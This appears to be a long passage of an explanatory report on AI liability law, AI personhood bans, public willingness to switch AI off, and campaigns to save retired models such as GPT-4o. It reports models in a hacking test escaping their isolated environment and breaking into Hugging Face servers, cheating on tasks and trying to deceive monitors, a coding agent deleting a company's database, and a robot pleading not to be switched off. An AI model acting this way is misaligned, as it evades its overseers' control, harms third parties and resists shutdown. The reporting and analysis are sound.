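The European Union gives victims a stronger claim for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products marketed from December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume part of what the victim would otherwise have to prove. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that results.

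An agent's autonomy may therefore help the victim in Europe. An agent that does something dangerous on its own initiative looks like a defective product, so a judge who blames the agent has already accepted part of the case for holding the manufacturer liable. Public opinion should also matter less than in the United States, because EU countries almost never use juries in civil cases.

However, the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. PocketOS could not have used it to recover the cost of its deleted database. Of the mock jurors' four cases, only the weight-loss case clearly involves harm that the directive covers. A court could also reduce the man's compensation in that case if he had been careless.

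Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, is narrower still. It governs automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). It will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it. Scoring or ranking people can count as material influence (Morrison Foerster, 2026). If such a tool leads to unlawful discrimination, the developer and the deployer (the business that used it) can each be liable according to their relative fault (Lowenstein Sandler). The rule doesn't apply to accidents like the one at PocketOS.

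A person turned down by a biased tool can hardly have been careless, so the AI's share of the blame is likely to go to the developer or the deployer rather than the victim. The bank-hacking scores suggest it would go to the developer. The developer received 47 percent of the blame that people placed on humans when the AI followed orders, and 69 percent when it chose the means. The developer's own score barely changed, but the user's fell sharply. A Colorado business might also escape some of the blame if its software had chosen its own way of ranking people. The shift would probably be smaller, though, because in the experiment, the user who left the means to the AI also hadn't asked for a crime.

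Developers and deployers can't fully avoid liability by contract. Mondaq reports that the law voids clauses in which one party agrees to cover liability for the other's violations.

### An electronic person with no money

In February 2017, the European Parliament suggested the opposite approach, asking the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" that would themselves be responsible for compensating their victims. Parliament worried that if robots make their own decisions, rules that require tracing harm back to a human may leave some victims with nobody to sue.

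Electronic personhood would let the law follow public opinion, because a court could assign the AI its own share of the fault. Whether this helps the victim depends on whether the AI has any money. If it has none, and each party owes only its own share, the victim goes without this much:

shortfall = loss × AI's blame / (AI's blame + humans' blame)

In the bank-hacking story with a negligent developer, the two humans received a combined 118 points of blame when the AI chose the means. Suppose a victim has lost $100,000 and jurors divide fault in proportion to these scores. With the humans' total held at 118, the shortfall is about $29,000 if the AI has 49 points, its score for following orders, and about $37,000 if it has 68, its score for choosing the means. So the victim collects less as people blame the AI more. If the law instead leaves the AI out and jurors keep the humans' shares in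 proportion, the humans owe the full amount.

A state can require owners to insure their AI systems, as it does with cars, without making the systems legal persons. Supporters of electronic personhood therefore can't justify it just by answering that the law could require every electronic person to carry insurance. The Parliament's resolution did propose compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. More than 150 experts also objected to electronic personhood in a 2018 open letter, arguing that it overestimated what robots could do and wrongly assumed that victims couldn't prove liability. The point about capabilities is much weaker now. The Parliament dropped the idea of personhood, and its 2020 proposals on AI liability stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

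Some people now favor legal status for a different reason. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue would make humans safer, because AIs would then have more to gain from cooperating with people than from fighting them. Their argument assumes the AIs have lasting goals that property would help them achieve. But an AI with such goals could also spend its money on computing power or political influence, so the same rights might make it more dangerous.

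The case for electronic personhood is strongest for an AI that no human controls, because it has no owner to insure it. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose a different answer for such systems, based on medieval English animal law. According to Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026), they sort AI systems by how risky they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them.

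| | Someone is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot for small businesses | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have modified |
| High risk | Pit bull: software that prioritizes emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

An AI with an owner can be compared to a dog, whether a Pomeranian or a pit bull, whose owner pays for the harm it does. An AI without an owner is more like a wild animal. In medieval England, people tolerated foxes but set out to eliminate wolves. In this comparison, the lack of an owner is a reason to get a dangerous AI under control, whereas the European Parliament saw it as a reason to make a robot a legal person. Legal personhood wouldn't help much with a wolf-like AI unless a court could find it and seize its assets.

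### The break-in at Hugging Face

Farrar describes a July 2026 incident as one version of the wolf scenario. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had deliberately left some safeguards off. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but the models got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI (2026), they were looking for solutions to the test. METR, an independent evaluator, later concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

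But these agents had an obvious owner, so they look more like pit bulls that escaped the yard. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance and wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

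The suit accuses only the company of breaking the law, but it describes the models as wrongdoers. Bonta wrote that they "cheat on tasks", try to deceive their monitors and engage in "malicious and unauthorized behavior". OpenAI used milder language. Its July statement called the models "hyperfocused" on the test, which makes them sound more overeager than criminal, and its reply to the suit referred to "misaligned model activity".

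News outlets preferred the word "rogue". Fatimah (2026) attributed the description to OpenAI in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, but the word doesn't appear in the company's statement. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) put it in quotation marks. A group of officials alleged in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the model had gained unauthorized access to several networks, but they faulted OpenAI for failing to test it responsibly.

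Suing the company and not the models fits the tool prediction but isn't evidence for it, because an attorney general can't sue a model, whatever he thinks of it. The wording of a lawsuit also doesn't show what the public thinks.

The suit shows that blame for an agent can add to blame for its developer. In the mock jury study, by contrast, any points jurors gave the AI had to come out of someone else's share. The more malicious the models seem, the more reckless testing them without enough safeguards looks. If people come to see agents as more capable of wrongdoing, suits like this one may become easier to win.

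OpenAI and California already disagree about foreseeability, which AB 316 leaves open in the cases it covers. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the break-in "unprecedented", while California calls it "entirely foreseeable". Both descriptions could be true, since it is not very surprising that models hack something when they are being tested on hacking with their usual restrictions relaxed. OpenAI also wrote in July that it expects incidents involving AI agents to become more common, which will make it difficult for any developer to call the next one unforeseeable.

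### Orangutans, rivers and robots

Several states have gone further than leaving AI out of lawsuits and have barred it from becoming a legal person. The table lists six, with the latest known status of each measure.

| State | Status |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Law since 2024, with a court challenge pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Bill through the legislature by April 2026 |
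| Oklahoma | Bill through the House, 94 to 2, in March 2026 |
| Ohio | Bill in a House committee in April 2026 and still pending in June |

The Tennessee entry comes from JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), and the April status of Ohio's bill comes from the Ohio House of Representatives' page for *House Bill 469*. Most of the other entries come from The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), in which Tony Rost counts at least nine states with such laws or bills.

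Many of these measures have little to do with AI agents. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) reports that Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's law, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The Associated Press' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'* reported that she wanted to stop people from using personhood to expand environmental protection. A Washington State bill, which followed a local vote to give a river legal rights, covers the same 11 categories as the Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which lists AI with weather, plants and astronomical objects.

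Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma sponsor, argued in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and mentioned people who try to marry their AI companions. Rost reports that Maynard also wanted to prevent companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". A law like California's could do that without mentioning personhood.

Ohio's bill has the most detailed rules on liability. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* voids any attempt to hold an AI liable and makes harm the responsibility of "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI". Developers and manufacturers may be liable if a defect caused the harm. Read literally, this would make PocketOS both the victim of the deletion and the party responsible for it, unless the company could prove a defect. But the bill also defines "owner" broadly enough to include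 whoever created the AI, which makes it less clear who would be responsible. Still, it generally tends to place blame for an AI's actions on the nearest human, whom Elish calls a moral crumple zone. If the public blames agents more, users in Ohio may be the ones held liable.

### Protection without personhood

The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of a person. A legislator who bans AI personhood only to stop companies from blaming their software therefore also prevents the software from having a person's rights.

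Denying AI legal personhood doesn't rule out every kind of protection. The law often protects those it doesn't hold responsible, much as people care about a baby without blaming it. Idaho and Utah both deny personhood to animals but punish people for cruelty to them. Either state could pass a similar law against mistreating AI systems and keep its ban on AI personhood. Legal personhood doesn't depend on being able to feel, since the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022) explicitly preserves the personhood of corporations.

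The bans do prevent an AI from suing in its own name and judges from recognizing its rights before legislators do. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), which challenges Utah's law, points out that the ban binds courts as well as the legislature. The group campaigns for animals, but AI would also benefit if the group won and the court struck down the whole law.

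Ohio's bill would rule out more than Utah's ban, because it declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. Cruelty laws assume a victim that can suffer, so this clause would undermine a law protecting AI in a way that Utah's ban does not. The clause also adds almost nothing to accountability, because the bill's separate liability clauses would work just as well without it. California holds companies accountable without taking a position on what AI can feel.

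A defender of the clause could reply that companies might resist regulation by claiming their AI has feelings. Rost acknowledges this worry but thinks lawmakers could address it without settling the question permanently. He proposes that the bans expire after, say, ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific finding trigger a review. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

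Any later legislature can repeal these laws, so Rost overstates his case when he writes that they close the question permanently. He also treats all of them as laws about consciousness, although the Idaho and Utah statutes don't mention it. An expiry date would still make a difference, because the present bans stay in force unless people who want to protect AI win a vote to repeal them.

Legislators are most likely to pass new bans after an AI has done serious damage, when voters want to make sure a company pays. If those bans copy Ohio's wording, more blame for AI agents would reduce their legal protection, even if the public cared about them as much as before.

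## Switching an AI off: acceptance of human oversight

Liability laws mostly apply after an AI has done harm. Human oversight, in which people watch an AI and can correct or stop it, can prevent the harm, but only if someone is willing to intervene. Greater autonomy could increase or reduce that willingness. It makes AI seem more threatening, which is a reason to keep the ability to switch it off. But people may find it harder to switch off an AI that seems to have feelings or a will of its own.

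### A robot that asked to stay on

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this reluctance in a German laboratory. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with a humanoid robot called Nao, planning a week of activities and playing a question game. They thought they were helping to test an algorithm, but an experimenter was choosing the robot's lines from another room. A voice over the loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they wanted to.

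For about half the participants, the robot objected, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared it would not "brighten up again". Of the 43 people who heard this, 30 switched the robot off and 13 left it on, compared with 1 who left it on among the 42 whose robot stayed silent. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15.

The researchers also made the robot either chatty, with jokes and stories about itself, or businesslike. This had no reliable effect on whether people switched it off. People liked the chatty robot more, and those who liked the robot more reported slightly more stress afterwards. A friendly manner may therefore make switching a machine off feel worse without making people less likely to do it.

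Horstmann and colleagues interpret the objection as a sign of autonomy, but the robot expressed a wish and a fear together. Of the 14 people who left it on, eight felt sorry for it and six didn't want to act against its will. Some gave more than one reason, and three mentioned that they had been free to choose. Pity and reluctance to override the robot's will differ in the same way as sympathy for a child and respect for a rational being's wishes. A better test would use one robot that asks to stay on because it hasn't finished its work, and another that says it is afraid of the dark but asks for nothing.

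The people who did switch the robot off took 10 seconds on average if it had objected and 4.7 if it had not. They took longest, an average of 14.4 seconds, when a businesslike robot suddenly pleaded with them. The standard deviation in that group was 15.4 seconds, larger than the average, so a few very slow people probably account for much of the delay. Horstmann and colleagues think the outburst clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot. If so, some of the hesitation came from confusion rather than mercy. A coding agent that pleaded not to be switched off during a database repair would presumably cause the same confusion.

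People with very negative attitudes toward robots hesitated for about the same time whether or not the robot objected. This suggests that threat and sympathy may not simply add up, because someone who already finds robots threatening may disregard a robot's plea. The finding concerns only how long people waited, though, and only the 69 participants whose times the researchers could analyze.

The result is dated. The experiment took place four years before ChatGPT came out, and only a few participants had met the robot before. People who talk to chatbots every day may have become used to machines that express feelings, or more attached to them.

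The participants were also free to do as they liked, unlike most people who oversee machines as a job. Horstmann and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people were given instructions. In a replication of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, every participant gave a robot the strongest electric shock, though many felt uncomfortable. In another experiment, everyone obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer. An employee ordered to shut down a misbehaving agent will therefore probably do so more reliably than a user at home who has to decide alone.

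### Hurting a chatbot for a bonus

*Moral Concern for AI* tested how reluctant people are to harm a modern chatbot. In its "AI Harm Game", 498 Americans played three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each round they could harm the AI for a small bonus or spare it. The AI vividly simulated suffering if harmed and expressed gratitude if spared. Participants were generally skeptical that AI can suffer, yet they harmed it in only 47 percent of rounds and became less willing to do so as the game went on.

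People can evidently be reluctant to hurt an AI without believing that it feels anything, so telling users that a chatbot is only software may not make them comfortable about shutting it down. But people may give up a small bonus for reasons that have little to do with concern for the AI. Descriptions of agony are unpleasant to read, thanks are pleasant, and few people want a researcher to see them being cruel for a little money.

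The 47 percent figure is also little help in estimating how often people would refuse to stop a dangerous AI, because players could harm the AI only for their own gain, whereas someone who stops an agent is usually protecting other people. A person who wouldn't hurt a chatbot for a bonus might stop it at once to protect a company's customer data.

Women and older people were more reluctant to harm the AI, and people who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing. If the same is true of switching an AI off, the people who find it easiest may not be those the public would most trust to decide.

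### Robots that can ignore a command

Autonomy without any display of feeling seems to have the opposite effect. In *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), Americans watched a video of robots doing various tasks. Some learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that they could only follow commands.

Participants who saw the supposedly autonomous robots thought robots in general were more threatening, both to jobs, resources and safety ("realistic threats") and to human identity and distinctiveness. They also had more negative attitudes toward robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped to explain the opposition statistically, and realistic threats were often the stronger factor.

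This differs from the experiments with the assistant Corion, in which autonomy had no detectable effect on support for bans. One likely reason is that Złotowski and colleagues told people that the autonomous robots could disobey. Corion could turn itself on and choose its own reading, but it never ignored an order. People may mind a machine's independence much less than its ability to refuse a command.

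If that is right, a reliable off switch should remove much of the threat, and people might accept a very autonomous robot as long as someone could stop it. The video experiment can't show this, because it changed autonomy and disobedience together. It also measured opposition to research, and someone who wants robots under firm human control may not object to research on them.

A person can also feel threatened by a robot and drawn to it at the same time. Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Robocalypse?*, call this ambivalence, which they describe as an unpleasant state in which strong positive and strong negative evaluations conflict. Someone deciding whether to switch off a powerful machine that pleads to stay on would be a good example.

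### Decisions people don't want machines to make

Oversight also includes choosing whether a human or a machine makes a decision. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) asked Americans and Canadians how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to make decisions on which lives or freedom depend. They recruited about 240 people for each of the four studies in the table. Each participant rated either the human or the machine on a scale from 1 to 5.

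| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and death on the road | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |

These effects are large, several times the size of autonomy's effect on care. In the surgery and drone stories, the human and the machine made the same choice with the same result, so participants weren't just assuming that the machine would choose worse. In other studies, Bigman and Gray found that people were averse to a machine making the decision even when it turned out well.

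They argue that people object partly because machines seem to lack a complete mind. In the parole study, the machine's lower perceived agency statistically accounted for about half of the gap in acceptability, and its lower perceived experience for about a tenth. In the drone study, agency accounted for about a sixth and experience for two-thirds. But participants in the drone study had read that the computer was "totally lacking in emotional compassion", while the parole description didn't mention compassion. This wording may largely explain why experience mattered so much in the drone study.

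The parole result raises the possibility that people will demand less oversight of more agentic AI. If people object to machine decisions because machines seem unable to think and plan, an AI that visibly thinks and plans should meet less resistance. But the parole result is only a correlation, and Bigman and Gray didn't vary autonomy. The people who read about cars and drones knew that the machine was "autonomous" and still didn't want it to decide.

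Bigman and Gray also tried three ways to reduce the aversion. It helped to limit the machine to giving advice and have a human make the final decision. Emphasizing the machine's expertise helped only when its advantage over humans was especially obvious. Making the machine seem more able to feel didn't help.

An AI that expresses emotions may therefore make people reluctant to switch it off without making them more willing to let it make decisions. This combination is bad for the public, because people would hesitate to stop a machine they don't want in charge.

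### Polls on human control in 2026

These experiments are old for AI research, but recent polling suggests that Americans still want humans in control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press and NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The poll also found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow.

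CBS News' September 2026 poll *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Even so, Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. This fits the idea that fear of autonomous AI leads people to want to control it more than ban it.

People also distinguish between AI that helps and AI that decides, as they did in Bigman and Gray's study of machines that only advise. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, which reports an August 2026 survey, found that people were more open to AI assisting with some high-stakes decisions than to AI making them alone. Personal use of AI had risen to 68 percent of Americans, from 45 percent in late 2024, so familiarity evidently hasn't removed the wish for supervision. But use isn't always a sign of trust, since nearly a third of employed adults said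 their job requires them to use AI.

Distrust of AI's moral judgment is widespread too. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 citizens, conducted from May 29 to June 1, three-quarters thought AI incapable of making ethical decisions (Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*). Some of this distrust may reflect general wariness of AI rather than judgments about particular uses. In a CBS News survey of 2,500 adults in March 2026, people who didn't want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose its use for military analysis.

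The figure of 8 in 10 is impressive but easy to overrate. About as many people said that protecting workers was important, and the question didn't cover what people would give up for human control, such as a faster diagnosis or a cheaper taxi. It also didn't cover which humans should have that control. Someone who wants human control might trust neither the government nor the company that built the AI.

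The question was also about AI in general, and wanting control over a technology is different from switching off a machine that is begging you not to. Suppose 80 percent of a group called human control important and 30 percent left a pleading robot on, as in the German experiment. Even if everyone in the other 20 percent left it on, at least 10 percent of the group must have called human control important and still left the robot on. The two figures come from very different populations, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how polls could overstate people's readiness to use the control they ask for.

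### The dispute over handing over decisions

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much control people should keep over superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems once this is safe. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

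She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, he had said of decisions on which lives and safety depend that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that people would often want to keep control themselves, even where their judgment was worse than the AI's. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

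Executives at other companies took the opposite position without naming Anthropic. Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, called the belief that humans will surrender agency "extraordinarily common" among people who work on AI safety, but added that not all of them think the surrender is good.

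Amodei rejected the report the same day. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reported that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but thinks letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug is clearly desirable in many cases. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he didn't address his previous remarks.

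He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control without changing how they build their products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with this criticism.

So nobody was publicly defending rule by AI. The remaining disagreement is about which tasks count as governing and whether a general promise of human control means much. Amodei has a point about slogans, since it is easy to adopt a position that 8 in 10 Americans share. But a popular position can also be sincere. His own distinction between doing a task and exercising power over people is also hard to apply to some cases, such as an AI that decides who gets parole, which does both.

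Supporters of handing decisions to machines often compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should let a car drive if statistics show it drives more safely than they do. This argument from expertise is probably most persuasive for driving, the machine decision that Bigman and Gray's participants found least unacceptable. It may persuade fewer people about parole or war, where no measure as simple as a crash count can settle who decides better.

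Politicians have noticed the public mood. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, argued in the same week that God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents". Mills also reports that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of a handover is adding to a public backlash. Everyone quoted here argued about human freedom, safety and competence, and none of them suggested that overruling an AI might wrong it.

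### Which systems people will hesitate to switch off

Sympathy is more likely to matter in private, between a user and a machine that talks. The table combines the evidence on threat and feeling into a guess about four kinds of system.

| System | Threat | Signs of feeling | Likely reaction to oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with access to live data | High | Few | Popular, especially after an accident |
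| AI that decides on parole or drone strikes | High | Few | Popular, and most people want a human to decide |
| Companion chatbot | Low | Many | May feel cruel to its users |
| Companion that acts on its own and objects to being stopped | High | Many | Divided |

People will probably accept oversight most readily for the AI agents that businesses use, because these agents' autonomy makes them seem risky and most give people little reason to feel sorry for them. Autonomy does make people care somewhat more about an AI, but in the experiments this effect was small compared with people's aversion to machines making moral decisions. People also care less about an agent after it has done damage, so few are likely to object when a company shuts it down.

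Companion chatbots are the opposite case. They are good at expressing emotion, and their users may be deeply attached to them. A company that limits or retires one for safety reasons could anger its customers, even if most of the public approves.

The last row is the hardest to predict. Strangers would probably see a companion that resists being stopped as a reason for stricter control, while its user might see someone in distress, even if both heard the same sentence. The German students' robot only asked to stay on. The same plea from a more powerful machine might make more people afraid than sympathetic.

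Acceptance should also depend on the kind of oversight. Approving an agent's actions in advance doesn't seem to hurt it, whereas erasing it might look like killing it. The robot in the German experiment said it was scared of not waking up again, and people might have felt less sorry for it if they had known that it would restart the next morning with its memory intact. People could therefore find it easier to press a pause button that visibly preserves everything than a delete button, even if they doubt that the machine feels anything.

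## Campaigns for AI welfare

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for nearly 15 months. Willison (2025) noted from the release notes that ChatGPT reopened old conversations in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Thousands of users protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, and did not restore it.

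The protests can show which AI systems people will make an effort for, rather than which they rate highly in a survey. They also raise the question of whether the people who fight for an AI are worried about the AI or about themselves, which the experiments mostly don't address.

### Losing a friend or killing one

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts over the first nine days. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks. Most posts fitted none of Lai's categories.

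The title is a plea from one of the posts, and it sounds like concern for the model. Other users described their own loss. One had lost a "digital friend", and another wished for "a chance to say goodbye". People who grieve for a friend are usually sad both for themselves and for the friend, so mourning alone doesn't show which kind of concern these users felt. Lai's 27 percent therefore measures attachment, and we can't tell how many of these users thought OpenAI had wronged the model.

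Studies of companion users find a similar mixture. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), which analyzed a Reddit community, found that members saw the move to GPT-5 as a change in the companion itself. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes users who believe their companion is intact but trapped behind the platform's restrictions, and who keep trying to "rescue" it. These users come closer to seeing the AI as a victim, though a rescue would also give them their companion back.

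The protesters mostly blamed people, accusing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of cruelty and betrayal. One user asked others not to hate GPT-5, writing, "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy." This user evidently saw GPT-5 as something people could hate, but blamed the company instead, as people would under the tool prediction.

Losing the choice of model also made people angry. Lai found language about rights in 15 percent of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice, and in 52 percent of posts with words such as "forced". The second figure comes from only 31 posts, and someone who writes that a company "forced" a product on them is already close to complaining about rights. In February 2026, campaigners cited these figures in the *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) as proof that the uprising was "mathematically predictable", although Lai claims only an association.

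### What the protesters wanted

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. About 27,600 contained an explicit demand. The table shows how common the main demands were. A post could contain more than one.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain itself and take responsibility | 46% |
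| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop interfering with how the model behaves | 21% |
| Let users choose their model | 20% |
| Stop stigmatizing users | 13% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of people or AI | 12% |
| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve the model for the long term | 4% |

Few posts clearly demanded anything for GPT-4o's own sake. The 12 percent includes claims about the rights of humans and users, so the share concerned with AI must be smaller. But someone who wanted to save the model's life would probably have asked OpenAI to keep it available, which counts as a demand for access. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, to sort the posts and hasn't yet tested how reliably it sorted the demands.

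The press release is easier to interpret. It demanded access to the model, a public apology and the release of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. It called GPT-4o a "cognitive asset" and an accessibility aid for neurodivergent people. It also complained that an OpenAI employee had written "Poor 5.1", expressing sympathy for a newer model instead of for a frustrated customer. That complaint fits a consumer movement better than a movement for AI welfare.

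The campaign to save GPT-4o reduced its demands over time, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). About thirty people held a vigil with paper cranes outside OpenAI's offices on February 28. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI for the model's weights, or at least a promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded by October.

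The demand that OpenAI promise not to delete the weights is the most informative about motive, because keeping that promise would not give users access to the model. People might want it for the model's sake, though they might also hope that OpenAI will restore access one day. This demand seems less popular than continued access. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition for OpenAI to release the model and not delete it, had 472 signatures in October, compared with 23,930 for the main petition to keep GPT-4o available. The main petition's ten-month head start can hardly explain a fiftyfold difference.

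OpenAI treated the dispute as a matter of customer satisfaction. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some users needed more time and liked the model's "conversational style and warmth". It said it was now retiring the model because newer ones had improved and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. In the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that some users would be frustrated but didn't discuss the model's welfare.

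Campaigners objected that most of ChatGPT's users had free accounts and couldn't choose GPT-4o. They have a point:

share of eligible users = share of all users / fraction who are eligible

If one user in 20 could choose the model, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those with a choice. But the campaigners also estimate that ChatGPT has about 800 million users. At that size, 0.1 percent is 800,000 people, more than 30 times the number who signed the main petition, so most people who still used GPT-4o apparently didn't campaign for it.

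### Who would sign a petition for a coding agent?

People loved the chatbot GPT-4o for its manner. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model, but Lai reports that many protesters found it less creative and less reliable than GPT-4o. One protester didn't care whether GPT-5 was smarter, saying, "A lot of smart people are assholes." Wu identified six main reasons for keeping GPT-4o, including emotional trust, its style of conversation and the lack of an adequate substitute, but none concerned its ability to act on its own.

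The closest example of a system valued mainly for its work is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in August 2026. *Save ChatGPT O3* (2026), a petition with a goal of 10,000 signatures, had 52 after about six weeks. It praised o3's answers and usefulness to students and professionals. The comparison with GPT-4o is rough because far more people had used GPT-4o, and the petition may have failed just because it was poorly organized.

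People also campaign for products that nobody regards as victims. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asks OpenAI to preserve an "established interface" that customers depend on. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5.6 in November 2026, users called it painful and complained that the replacement was inferior. A protest against an AI's retirement is therefore poor evidence of moral concern unless the protesters also mention the AI's interests.

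In *AI rights will divide us*, the psychologist Lucius Caviola predicts that people will care about the AIs they talk to and neglect the many that work in the background, just as they love their pets and overlook animals in factory farms. Companies would then do little for background systems while making sure that companion AIs seem happy. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database would be somewhere in between, since it works in the background but can also write an apology.

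An AI can be both a companion and a worker, though. On Change.org's topic page *4o*, a supporter with a spinal cord injury describes GPT-4o, which she calls Cleo, as both her "professional writing partner" and a "treasured family member". A coding agent with a name, a friendly manner and a memory of past projects might win similar loyalty, for reasons that have little to do with its autonomy.

### Measures meant to protect the models

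Some measures are explicitly meant to benefit the AI. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end a conversation if a user persisted with abusive or harmful requests. The company said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status and described the feature as a precaution. Users lose little, because they can start a new conversation immediately.

量子位 reports that in November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them about their development and any preferences about future models. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. When the model responded in its interview that it would like to keep writing, Anthropic gave it a blog.

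The keep4o coalition asked OpenAI for much the same promise about weights. But Anthropic's policy isn't purely about welfare either. The company also mentioned users' attachment to particular models and the risk that a model facing replacement might misbehave to avoid it. These measures are weak evidence of public opinion, because a company can adopt them without public demand. They may still influence public opinion, because a retired model with a blog looks much more like someone with a life to lose than a file on a server does.

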